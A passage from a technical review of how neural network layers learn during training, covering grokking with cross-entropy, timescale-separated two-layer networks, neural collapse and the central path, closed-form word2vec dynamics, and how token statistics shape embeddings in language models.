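The theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not apply to cross-entropy because, as they put it, the set of solutions lies at infinity. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by making its outputs larger, so without weight decay the weights grow without limit. They also note that grokking without weight decay occurs in classification but, to their knowledge, not in regression. The million-step run of Power and colleagues would fit this pattern. It was a classification task without weight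 decay, so it doesn't contradict a theory restricted to squared error.

With weight decay, cross-entropy can level off well above zero. In the 20 networks of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, the training loss varied by less than 8% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The share of variation in the hidden activations that depends only on $a+b$ rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. In a one-block transformer, the training loss even increased as the network generalised. These networks learn new features after fitting their data, but not by moving along a set of zero loss.

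Other papers apply norm minimisation to transformers under looser assumptions. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) cites both Musat and Boursier et al., but its proofs require only that each update shrinks the squared weight norm by a fixed fraction and adds at most a bounded amount. Several common optimisers, including AdamW, satisfy this if the gradients are bounded. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) assumes that a corrective force proportional to the weight decay keeps the network at zero loss, and predicts generalisation when the margin between right and wrong answers reaches a threshold. A fitted constant accounts for AdamW's effect on the timing.

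*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides the process into three stages. The network first memorises the training data using an imperfect version of the Fourier features. Weight decay then removes the remaining noise and concentrates the features on a few frequencies. Musat's simulation has no memorisation stage because it starts from random embeddings with an output layer that already fits every training pair.

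## Networks whose output layer learns fastest

An experimenter can bring a network close to Musat's assumption by giving the output layer a much higher learning rate than the layers before it. For some two-layer networks, theorists have proved that the inner layer then learns the right features. Researchers usually train all the layers of a deep image classifier at one rate, and they have measured how far the output layer is from its optimum in such networks. This work mostly concerns simple curves, random data and photographs rather than arithmetic, but it uses the same closure, variable projection.

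### Steps that move to the jumps

Marion and Berthier train a network on a function of one variable $x$ between 0 and 1 that is constant except for a few jumps. The network adds up $m$ smoothed steps:

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x-u_j}{\eta}\right).$$

Step $j$ has position $u_j$ and height $a_j$, and $\eta$ sets how gradual the steps are. The heights are the output weights, and the positions are parameters of the inner layer. The positions learn at $\varepsilon$ times the rate of the heights, so $\varepsilon$ is $1/\kappa$ in the earlier notation.

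If the heights are always optimal and the steps perfectly sharp, the only error is in the gap around each jump, between the nearest step on its left and the nearest on its right. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distances of these two steps from a jump of size $\Delta$. The gap contributes $\tfrac12\Delta^2pq/(p+q)$ to the reduced cost, and in the slow time $\tau=\varepsilon t$ the two steps approach the jump according to

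$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}=-\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\frac{q^2}{(p+q)^2},\qquad \frac{dq}{d\tau}=-\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\frac{p^2}{(p+q)^2}.$$

The step nearest the jump moves fastest, and the other steps barely move. Since $p^3-q^3$ stays constant, where $p$ and $q$ are two steps' distances from the jump, we can work out where the farther step stops. If the two start at distances of 0.02 and 0.04, the farther one has only moved to 0.038 when the nearer one reaches the jump. The trained network therefore uses one step per jump and leaves the rest close to where they started.

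Marion and Berthier prove that a small positive $\varepsilon$ gives the same result. Starting from random positions, gradient flow reaches any chosen accuracy with high probability by time $6/(\varepsilon\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is now a lower bound on the size of the jumps. The number of steps required depends on the length of the shortest constant piece but not on the accuracy, whereas the kernel and mean-field theories need infinitely many neurons. In the proof, the distance between the heights and their best response shrinks to a remainder proportional to $\varepsilon$, as Tikhonov's theorem suggests. This argument requires the steps to stay apart, because when two steps are at nearly the same position, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the output, so the loss is almost flat in that direction.

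The theorem requires an extremely small ratio $\varepsilon$. For a target with five pieces of equal length, values between $-1$ and 1, and jumps of at least 1, a 10% chance of failure and modest accuracy require 238 steps and $\varepsilon$ below about $2.5\times10^{-26}$ times an unspecified constant. In the experiments, $2\times10^{-5}$ was small enough. Stochastic gradient descent on noisy samples first adjusted the heights, then moved the nearest step to each jump, and recovered the target almost perfectly. With $\varepsilon=1$ and everything else unchanged, all the steps moved and one jump was left without a step. Tests with higher-dimensional inputs and with ReLU units showed a similar contrast. The main experiments compare only these two ratios, so they do not show whether a factor of 10 or 100 between the layers would be enough.

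### Learning a curve one degree at a time

In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023) study a network that averages $m$ neurons of the form $a_i\,\sigma(\langle u_i,x\rangle)$, where each $u_i$ has length 1. The input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the target $\varphi(\langle u_*,x\rangle)$ depends on $x$ only through its component along one unknown direction $u_*$. The output weights $a_i$ learn $1/\varepsilon$ times as fast as the directions $u_i$, and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero only after $m$ and $d$ have gone to infinity.

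The group expands $\varphi$ and the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs, with coefficients $\varphi_k$ and $\sigma_k$ at degree $k$. They propose that the network learns the target one degree at a time and the loss drops by $\tfrac12\varphi_k^2$ when it learns degree $k \ge 1$. The table gives the predicted times for three ratios, with $|\sigma_1\varphi_1|$ and the unspecified constants set to 1.

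| Part of the target | Time at which the network learns it | $\varepsilon=10^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | $10^{-8}$ |
| Degree 1 | $\tfrac14\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| Degree 2 | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Degree 3 | $\varepsilon^{1/6}$ | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
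| Degree 4 | $\varepsilon^{1/8}$ | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Even when the output layer learns a hundred million times as fast as the rest of the network, the learning times for degrees 3 and 4 differ by only about a factor of two. When it learns 100 times as fast, the times for degrees 2 and above are so close together that the separate drops in the loss would probably merge into one.

The time for degree 1 also shows that a fast output layer is not always at its best response. In many dimensions, a random direction $u_i$ is almost perpendicular to $u_*$, so the overlap $s_i=\langle u_i,u_*\rangle$ starts near zero. As long as the network has not learned the degree-1 part,

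$$\varepsilon\frac{da_i}{dt}\approx\sigma_1\varphi_1\,s_i,\qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt}\approx\sigma_1\varphi_1\,a_i.$$

Each of the two quantities drives the other's growth, so they grow together at the rate $|\sigma_1\varphi_1|/\sqrt\varepsilon$, with $s_i$ about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the size of $a_i$. Their product, which determines the output, becomes of order 1 when $a_i$ reaches about $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$. The table gives the time this takes. Because the overlaps are so small, fitting the target at once would require very large output weights, and the actual weights take time to grow. Tikhonov's theorem does not apply here, because the loss has very little curvature in the output weights as long as the features carry no information about the target.

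Berthier and colleagues prove this order of learning in several special cases and support it elsewhere with a heuristic argument and simulations. If the activation function lacks degree $k$, the network never learns the degree-$k$ part of the target. The order also fails if the target has neither a constant nor a degree-1 part, and Berthier and colleagues expect trouble whenever the target is missing any degree above zero. Where the order holds, the number of samples needed for any fixed degree grows in proportion to $d$. A network in the kernel regime needs about $d^k$ samples for degree $k$, because its features do not turn towards $u_*$.

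### Very wide networks with an optimal output layer

Barboni and colleagues take the ratio to infinity and keep the output weights at their ridge-regression optimum throughout. They describe a very wide two-layer network by the density $\mu$ of its features, that is, by how its neurons are distributed over the possible inner weights. The target comes from a "teacher", a network of the same kind with feature density $\bar\mu$. As the penalty on the output weights goes to zero, the reduced cost becomes, apart from constant factors,

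$$\mathcal L(\mu)=\int\frac{\bar\mu(\omega)^2}{\mu(\omega)}\,d\omega.$$

This is the squared size of the smallest output layer that reproduces the target, the same kind of quantity that drives the embeddings in Musat's equation for modular addition. Suppose the teacher has half its features in each of two regions, while the network in training has 10% in one and 90% in the other. The few neurons in the sparse region need large output weights, so the squared size is $0.25/0.1+0.25/0.9=2.78$, compared with 1 if the two densities matched.

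For a uniform teacher, and in a suitable unit of time, the gradient flow of this cost is

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\left(\frac{1}{\mu^2}\nabla\mu\right).$$

The equation resembles the heat equation, except that the conductivity is $1/\mu^2$, so features spread fastest through regions that contain few of them. Mathematicians call this ultra-fast diffusion. A theorem by Iacobelli, Patacchini and Santambrogio shows that $\mu$ converges to $\bar\mu$ exponentially fast. It requires both densities to be initially bounded and nowhere close to zero, which rules out a teacher with a finite number of neurons.

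With a positive penalty, Barboni and colleagues prove slower convergence, with the loss falling at least as fast as $1/t$. Their proof requires the features to stay well spread during training and the penalty to have its minimum at the teacher's output weight, whereas ordinary weight decay has its minimum at zero. For networks of finite width, their bound on the distance from the infinite-width limit is proportional to $N^{-1/d}e^{Ct}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $d$ the dimension. The bound grows exponentially with training time, and halving it takes $2^d$ times as many neurons. The theorems assume that the output layer is optimal from the start, so they don't cover moderate ratios of learning rates.

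Width alone does not make the output layer learn fastest. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* derives equations for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with large batches, in which the first layer aligns quickly and the output weights change slowly. Under some conditions, the slow change in the output weights makes the network lose features it had already learned.

### Neural collapse

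In deep classifiers, researchers have compared the output layer with its optimum directly. The comparison grew out of a regularity that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, in networks that go on training after they classify every training example correctly. Let $\mathbf h_{i,c}$ be the feature vector that the last hidden layer computes for example $i$ of class $c$. As training continues, these vectors approach a simple arrangement, which the three named neural collapse:

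- The features of each class gather at their class mean. More exactly, the scatter within classes vanishes relative to the spread of the class means.
- Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths, and any two of them form an angle with cosine $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes.
- The output weights for a class point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

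With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. With ten, any two means are 96.4 degrees apart, the largest angle that can separate every pair among ten vectors.

The original observations came from networks trained with cross-entropy. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2021), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, found the same four patterns with squared error in three standard architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and on five image datasets of ten classes each. They left out the larger CIFAR100 and ImageNet, where training with squared error needs additional rescaling.

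### Feature vectors that move freely

Most explanations of neural collapse drop all the layers below the last one. They treat each $\mathbf h_{i,c}$ as a free variable that gradient descent can move directly, as if every training image had its own entry in an embedding table. Mixon and colleagues proposed this unconstrained features model in 2020, and Fang and colleagues proposed the closely related layer-peeled model in 2021. The justification is that a deep network with many parameters can place its features almost anywhere.

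With squared error, free features of the same class attract each other as sums of embeddings with equal answers do in the derivation by Liu and colleagues. The features merge along every direction to which the output layer responds, and a small penalty on them removes any remaining differences. The images play no part in this, so the features would merge just as readily if the labels were random.

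The symmetric arrangement of the class means is harder to explain, and showing that it has the lowest loss does not prove that training reaches it. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) points out that gradient flow might stop at a bad local minimum instead. According to *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022), earlier work had ruled out such minima for cross-entropy with free features and proved that gradient flow on squared error converges to neural collapse.

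### The central path

Han and colleagues split the squared-error loss in a way that shows how far the output layer is from its optimum. Let $W$ be the network's actual output layer, with the biases included as extra weights, and let $W_{\mathrm{LS}}$ be the best output layer for the same features under squared error and weight decay. Let $S$ be the average of $\mathbf h\mathbf h^{\top}$ over the training examples, plus $\lambda I$. Then

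$$L=L_{\mathrm{LS}}+L_{\mathrm{LS}}^{\perp},\qquad L_{\mathrm{LS}}^{\perp}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl[(W-W_{\mathrm{LS}})\,S\,(W-W_{\mathrm{LS}})^{\top}\bigr].$$

The term $L_{\mathrm{LS}}$, the reduced cost, is the loss that the current features would give with the best output layer. The deviation $L_{\mathrm{LS}}^{\perp}$ is the extra loss from the actual output layer, and it is zero only when $W=W_{\mathrm{LS}}$. Han and colleagues call the set of states with zero deviation the central path.

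They measured both terms throughout training for all fifteen combinations of architecture and dataset. From an early epoch onwards, the deviation was negligible compared with $L_{\mathrm{LS}}$, apart from some outlying behaviour that they discuss separately. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) describes the same measurements more cautiously, calling the gap rather small compared with either loss. The output layer had no special learning rate, so these are the most realistic networks in which anyone has found that layer near its optimum.

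An output layer with an almost optimal loss can still move the features at the wrong speed. If the deviation were 1% of $L_{\mathrm{LS}}$ and weight decay contributed little, the outputs would still differ from those of the best output layer by about 10% of the remaining training error. Weight decay can make the discrepancy far worse. In the two-number network at $a=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the deviation is only 0.3% of the loss, but the reduced model is still 17 times too fast.

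The deviation $L_{\mathrm{LS}}^{\perp}$ also gives little weight to the directions in which the output layer learns slowest. With the features held fixed, gradient flow corrects $W$ along each eigenvector of $S$ at a rate equal to the eigenvalue, and the deviation multiplies the squared error along that eigenvector by the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is small in directions where the features hardly vary.

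Another advantage of the image networks over those that grok is that they train on many more images than they have features in the last layer, so the data completely determine the best output layer. With fewer examples than features, as in Musat's simulation, the data do not determine part of the output layer, and that part can stay far from its optimum without raising the training error. So the output layer's lag that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured on modular addition is compatible with what Han and colleagues found on images.

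### How collapse proceeds on the central path

On the central path, the features determine the output weights $W_{\mathrm{LS}}$, and the equation for the features has an exact solution under three more simplifications. Han and colleagues set weight decay to zero, treat the features as free variables with mean zero, and continually rescale them so that the scatter within classes stays the same in every direction. They justify the rescaling by noting that multiplying all the features by an invertible matrix multiplies $W_{\mathrm{LS}}$ by its inverse, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

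After the rescaling, the arrangement of the class means comes down to $C-1$ numbers $s_j$. Each is the spread of the means along one direction divided by the spread within classes, so it works as a signal-to-noise ratio. In terms of these numbers,

$$L_{\mathrm{LS}}=\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C-1}\frac{1}{1+s_j^2}.$$

The gradient flow leaves the directions alone and changes only their strengths. In a suitable unit of time,

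$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=\frac{s_j}{(1+s_j^2)^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log s_j+s_j^2+\tfrac14s_j^4=t+\text{constant}.$$

Every $s_j$ grows without limit, so the scatter within classes vanishes relative to the distances between the class means. The ratios between the $s_j$ also tend to 1, and equal strengths in all directions produce the symmetric arrangement. For example, strengths that start at 0.5 and 2 reach 4.23 and 4.34 by $t=100$. Growth is slow by then because $s_j$ increases only as the fourth root of time, so the total elapsed time must increase sixteenfold for $s_j$ to double.

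The theorem concerns the rescaled features. If the scatter in the original features is wider in some directions than in others, undoing the rescaling distorts the symmetric arrangement, so the original class means may not be separated by equal angles. Because the rescaling is continual, $t$ also does not correspond to a number of training steps. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* avoids the rescaling and proves that, under ordinary gradient flow on the central path, a measure of the variability within classes strictly decreases until it reaches zero.

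Han and colleagues divide $L_{\mathrm{LS}}$ into a part from the scatter within classes and a part from the positions of the class means. The formula for $L_{\mathrm{LS}}$ implies that, on the central path without weight decay, the first part is always $s_j^2$ times the second along each direction, so the first has to dominate once the signal exceeds the noise. In the image networks, the second part shrank fastest. Han and colleagues took this to mean that a network first spreads out its class means and then compresses each class around its mean, but the scatter part would have to dominate whichever the network did first.

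### Features that share weights

Real features cannot move independently, because the network computes all of them with the same lower-layer weights $\theta$. A change in $\theta$ that shifts the features of one cat picture also shifts those of other cats, and of some dogs. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\mathbf h_i$ with respect to $\theta$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{d\mathbf h_i}{dt}=-\sum_j\Theta_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf h_j},\qquad \Theta_{ij}=J_iJ_j^{\top}.$$

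The blocks $\Theta_{ij}$ make up the tangent kernel of the lower layers. The unconstrained features model replaces each $\Theta_{ii}$ with the identity matrix and sets all the other blocks to zero. This is exact for an embedding layer that receives one symbol at a time, but not for addition, where each number appears in many sums. In the usual split modulo 113, each embedding occurs about 68 times in the training set, so changing any hidden vector also changes others.

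A simple kernel, chosen here for illustration, shows the effect of this sharing. Suppose a force on one example moves every example in its class by $q$, moves that example by a further $r$, and does not move the other classes. With $N$ examples per class, the class mean responds to its average force at the rate $r+Nq$. The difference between two examples in the same class responds only at the rate $r$, because the shared part cancels. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with $q=r$ the class means would learn about 5,000 times as fast as the differences within classes shrink. If $r$ were zero, the classes would never collapse. In a real network the kernel changes during training, but the example shows that a model with free features can badly overstate how readily a class collapses to a point.

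Several papers therefore include the lower layers in the model again. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* does this partly, by considering a network built one layer at a time, in which each layer starts from the features of the previous one. For such a network, its result implies that the variability within classes declines gradually with depth.

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, criticise the unconstrained features model for ignoring the data. They analyse a three-layer network whose first two layers are very wide and whose last layer is linear. They show that the features nearly collapse to their class means wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, with a bound that tightens as these two quantities shrink. They also prove that gradient flow on squared error reaches such points. If the classes are well separated in the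 data, the network can both collapse and have a vanishing test error. The separation condition matters because features that can take any value collapse even with random labels, so collapse on the training set is not evidence of generalisation. Their results do not cover the symmetric arrangement of the class means.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that, with weight regularisation, the best solutions of deep residual networks and transformers are approximately collapsed under either cross-entropy or squared error, and that the approximation improves with depth. In their experiments on images and language, collapse also became more prominent in deeper networks. The proof shows that shared weights do not prevent a collapsed solution, but not that gradient descent finds one or that the output layer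 stays near its optimum during training.

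## Embeddings learned from word co-occurrence

Some models have almost nothing above the embedding layer to eliminate. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives every word a vector and trains the vectors to predict which words occur near each other in text. Training depends on the text only through the frequencies of words and word pairs, which stay fixed. For a slightly simplified version of word2vec, the equations for the embeddings have an exact solution.

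### How word2vec learns from word pairs

Training uses real pairs, which are words that appear close together in the text, and random pairs, which are words drawn independently according to their frequencies. Each word $i$ has one vector, $\mathbf w_i$, for when it is the centre word and another, $\mathbf w'_i$, for when it is a neighbour. With $x=\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf w'_j$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-x})$ for a real pair and $\log(1+e^{x})$ for a random one. Training therefore raises $x$ for words that tend to appear near each other and lowers it for words that don't.

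Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency of the pair $(i,j)$ among the real pairs. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that if the vectors could produce any table of products, the best product would be $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance.

However, a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and the vectors usually have only a few hundred entries, so their products can only approximate the PMI table. Word2vec does not find the approximation with the smallest squared error. A least-squares fit uses too much of its capacity on pairs of words that never occur together, whose PMI is minus infinity.

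### A loss with an exact solution

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, change the loss until they can solve it. They use one vector per word for both roles, $\mathbf w'_i=\mathbf w_i$, which removes the only other group of parameters. They also replace the logarithms by their expansion around $x=0$, $\log(1+e^{\mp x})\approx\log2\mp\tfrac12x+\tfrac18x^2$. Finally, they weight each pair by $1/(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)$, so that frequent words such as "the" do not dominate the training. Up to a constant factor, words $i$ and $j$ then contribute

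$$\frac{P_{ij}\left(\tfrac14x^2-x\right)+P_iP_j\left(\tfrac14x^2+x\right)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}=\tfrac14(x-M_{ij})^2-\tfrac14M_{ij}^2,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{2(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}.$$

The target matrix $M$ measures how far the co-occurrence of each pair of words departs from chance. For words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts, $M_{ij}$ is 1 and the PMI is 1.10. For words that never occur together, $M_{ij}$ is $-2$ while the PMI is minus infinity, so $M$ is much better suited to a least-squares fit.

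With the embeddings as the rows of a matrix $W$, the whole loss becomes

$$L(W)=\tfrac14\|WW^{\top}-M\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

Training now amounts to matrix factorisation, the search for a narrow matrix $W$ such that $WW^{\top}$ is close to $M$. With $d$ dimensions, the best $W$ keeps the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues must not be negative, because $WW^{\top}$ cannot have negative eigenvalues. In the Wikipedia data described below, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were non-negative, far more than the 200 needed.

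### One direction after another

In a suitable unit of time, the gradient flow is

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\tfrac12(M-WW^{\top})W.$$

Each eigenvector of $M$ assigns a number to every word, for example a high number to words about government. Suppose that each eigenvector starts out with its own axis in the embedding space, perpendicular to the others. The directions then do not affect one another. If $s$ is the size of the embeddings along one of them and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, or strength, then $ds/dt=\tfrac12s(\lambda-s^2)$. In terms of $u=s^2$,

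$$\frac{du}{dt}=u(\lambda-u).$$

To solve this, note that $\log\frac{u}{\lambda-u}$ has the derivative $\frac{\lambda}{u(\lambda-u)}\frac{du}{dt}=\lambda$, so it increases at a constant rate. Solving for $u$ gives

$$u(t)=\frac{\lambda}{1+(\lambda/u_0-1)\,e^{-\lambda t}},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve. It rises exponentially at first, passes half its final height at about $t=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\lambda}{u_0}$, and levels off at $\lambda$.

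Take two directions with strengths 2 and 1, both starting at $u_0=0.0001$.

| Strength | Time to 10% of final value | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.85 | 4.95 | 6.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.01 | 9.21 | 11.41 | 0.25 |

The stronger direction is 90% complete before the weaker one reaches 10%, so the loss falls in two separate steps. The weaker direction takes 1.86 times as long to reach its half-way point. This ratio rises to 1.95 when $u_0 = 10^{-12}$ and tends to 2 as $u_0$ goes to zero. Smaller starting embeddings lengthen the wait before each step, but the rise from 10% to 90% always takes $4.4/\lambda$.

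Saxe and colleagues had already derived this curve for two-layer linear networks, for the product $ab$ when $a=b$. They concluded that the time to learn a relationship between inputs and outputs is inversely proportional to its strength. Their solution requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. Karkada and colleagues suspect that reweighting the word pairs does for text what preparing the inputs this way does for images. Saxe and colleagues also trained a tanh network on 32 inputs with features generated from a tree of categories. Its learning curves resembled those of the linear network, but Saxe and colleagues warn that the resemblance probably depends on the problem.

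Real embeddings start at random, without a separate axis for each direction. Karkada and colleagues find the same sequence of steps from random starts as their size approaches zero. The flow equation shows why. While $W$ is tiny, the term $WW^{\top}$ has little effect, and the strongest direction outgrows the others. Once that direction reaches full strength, any part of a weaker direction that shares its axis shrinks, and only the perpendicular part can grow.

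### Training on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and the simplified model on 1.58 million English Wikipedia articles containing 2 billion words. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and used 200-dimensional embeddings. The predicted growth of the directions qualitatively matched the growth measured in word2vec. The leading directions also had similar meanings in both models. The words closest to the first direction were personal names such as "jones" and "scott". Those closest to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "adjacent" and "located". By the hundredth direction, the lists of closest words no longer made sense in either model.

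The table shows how well the embeddings complete analogies and agree with human ratings of word similarity (MEN and WordSim353, as rank correlations). The embeddings in the last three rows are the best 200-dimensional fits, calculated directly without training.

| Embeddings | Analogies completed | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
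| Best fit to $M$ | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Best fit to PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Best fit to PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The similarity ratings barely distinguish the first four rows. The analogies do, and there the fit to $M$ comes much closer to word2vec than either version of PMI. This is good evidence that the theory predicts the end state of ordinary word2vec, at least for frequent words. (The restricted vocabulary covers 53% of the analogy pairs in the benchmark.)

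The theory matches the path of training less closely. In a separate experiment on 41 million words of general English and news, Karkada and colleagues introduced the changes to the loss one at a time. Expanding the logarithms hardly affected how the directions grew. The reweighting produced the clean separation into steps, so in ordinary word2vec the steps overlap more than the theory describes. With the reweighting but the original logarithms, the weights also began to diverge late in training. The expanded loss prevents this because its minimum for a real pair is at $x=2$, whereas the original loss keeps falling as $x$ grows.

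### Analogies

An analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" holds in the embeddings if

$$\mathbf w_{\text{man}}-\mathbf w_{\text{woman}}\approx\mathbf w_{\text{king}}-\mathbf w_{\text{queen}}.$$

The four vectors then form a parallelogram. Unlike the effective loss of Liu and colleagues, the word2vec loss has no term that rewards parallelograms, so the parallelograms must come from the co-occurrence statistics. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) cite earlier observations that analogies already appear in the top eigenvectors of the matrix $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$.

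Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs for each kind of analogy, such as verbs and their past tenses, and compared the differences between the paired words' vectors. These differences behaved like a common vector plus random noise. Most of the common vector lay in a handful of the strongest directions. As the model learned more directions, the common vector stood out more clearly from the noise at first, then less clearly. The model tended to be best at completing the kinds of analogy with the clearest common vector.

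Adding dimensions to the embeddings distorts the analogy parallelograms without ruining the analogy scores. The predicted fourth vector is farther from the right word, but it is also farther from all the other words, so the right word often remains the nearest.

### When a transformer sits above the embeddings

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it, so pair frequencies are no longer enough to write down its loss. Its predictions also depend, again, on many layers besides the embeddings.

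Letting the vector for each context move freely, as in models of neural collapse, is one way to keep the exact solution. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) does this and recovers the successive S-curves of Saxe and colleagues for squared error. With a weighted squared error, all directions are learned at the same time, whereas reweighting sharpened the steps in word2vec. Learning in separate steps is therefore not a general property of learning from text. These solutions do not cover cross-entropy, which language models normally train with.

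Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, keep the cross-entropy loss and analyse training from small starting weights. Their basic network adds the embeddings of $L$ input tokens, applies an activation function, and scores each possible answer $\nu$ with an output vector $\mathbf u_\nu$. While all weights are small, the network gives each of the $V$ answers nearly the same probability. To leading order, the embedding of token $\alpha$ then moves according to

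$$\frac{d\mathbf w_\alpha}{dt}\approx L\,r_\alpha\,C_1\left(\sum_\nu P(\nu\mid\alpha)\,\mathbf u_\nu-\frac1V\sum_\nu\mathbf u_\nu\right).$$

Here $r_\alpha$ is the frequency of the token and $C_1$ is the slope of the activation at zero. Rare tokens move slowly because their $r_\alpha$ is small. The bracket depends on the data only through $P(\nu\mid\alpha)$, the distribution of answers for inputs that contain $\alpha$, so tokens with similar answer distributions move in similar directions. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) also concludes that this distribution is pivotal in shaping the embeddings.

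This early equation is an example of freezing, since it holds while the output vectors are still close to their random starting values. The full expansion of Yao and colleagues adds terms for the joint distribution of the answer and one other input token, then two others, and so on. Each additional token adds another small embedding factor, so with starting weights of typical size $d^{-\gamma}$, the term for $m$ other tokens is smaller than the leading one by a factor of order $d^{-m\gamma}$ and matters only once the embeddings have grown. The expansion shows which statistics can change the embeddings, but its coefficients depend on the current weights of the whole network, so unlike the solution for word2vec, it does not predict how the embeddings change over time.

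### From addition tables to a language model

Yao and colleagues first tested this on arithmetic, training on complete tables. In ordinary addition of the numbers 1 to 20, the number $a$ occurs equally often with each answer from $a+1$ to $a+20$. The answer distributions for $a$ and $b$ therefore have a cosine similarity of $1-|a-b|/20$, which is 0.95 for neighbours and 0.05 for 1 and 20. After 100 passes through the data, the similarities between embeddings showed the same banded pattern, and the embeddings lay in numerical order along a curve. In a longer run with 40 numbers, the embeddings of odd and even numbers later separated, a pattern not present in the answer distributions alone.

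In modular addition, every number occurs equally often with every answer. The same balance made the loss of Liu and colleagues flat on the full modular table. At first, the embeddings all turned in nearly the same direction and the network learned nothing useful. Later they formed a ring in which neighbouring numbers differed by 19. Other random starts led to different arrangements, so the statistics limit the outcome but don't determine it.

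Yao and colleagues also broke the balance on purpose by keeping the numbers 1 to 20 as inputs and varying the modulus. When the modulus was 4, 5, 10 or 20, which divide 20 evenly, the network needed thousands of passes to reach 95% accuracy on its training data. For the other moduli they tried, the answer distributions differed between numbers from the start, and the network typically needed only a few hundred passes. This is the strongest evidence that the simple statistics affect training and do not merely resemble its early results.

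The explanation based on small weights is less certain. The proof approximates the activation by a polynomial with fixed coefficients, but these arithmetic networks used ReLU. The slope of ReLU depends only on the sign of its input, so shrinking all the embeddings does not weaken its response to the other tokens. A polynomial that approximates ReLU on a smaller interval needs larger coefficients on its higher-order terms, which cancel the predicted suppression. The networks did learn the simple statistics first in the experiments, but small weights cannot fully explain this for ReLU.

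In a transformer, skip connections carry the current token's embedding straight to the output layer. Through this route, training moves the embedding according to the distribution of the tokens that follow it in the text. Attention adds similar statistics for earlier tokens, weighted by the attention each receives. Yao and colleagues tested the prediction on one transformer with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text. For the 200 most frequent tokens, the correlation between embedding similarity and next-token distribution similarity rose quickly from almost zero, peaked early in training, and then declined to a stable level above zero.

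They then asked whether statistics that include one earlier token explain the later embeddings. At each checkpoint they fitted a projection of these statistics to some of the tokens and tested it on the others. The error soon fell and stayed low. But these statistics also largely contain the next-token distribution, so a low error does not show how much the added context contributes. The description of this run omits the size of the starting weights, and the analysis leaves out the normalisation that the transformer applies before each block. The run supports the idea of an early phase in which simple statistics shape the embeddings, but it does not test whether small weights cause it.

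Much of the structure found in trained embeddings is already present in the text. Yao and colleagues projected next-token distributions onto a plane without using a network. The numbers lay roughly in order along a curve, the days of the week formed a cycle, and colours, countries and programming languages fell into separate groups. A circle of weekdays in a language model's embeddings is therefore not evidence that the layers above them have learned to calculate with dates. In the arithmetic experiments, a network with attention but no feedforward layers developed clearly structured embeddings for modular addition but still failed to learn the task.

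## Experiments that freeze, replace or re-time the embedding layer

A reduced model describes the embeddings as if the rest of the network were frozen, optimal or summarised by a few constants. Researchers can impose some of these conditions on a real network and see whether it still learns. They have frozen the rest of the network, supplied embeddings from another network, and made the embeddings learn faster than the other layers, mostly in small networks that learn arithmetic.

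### A random network between trained embeddings

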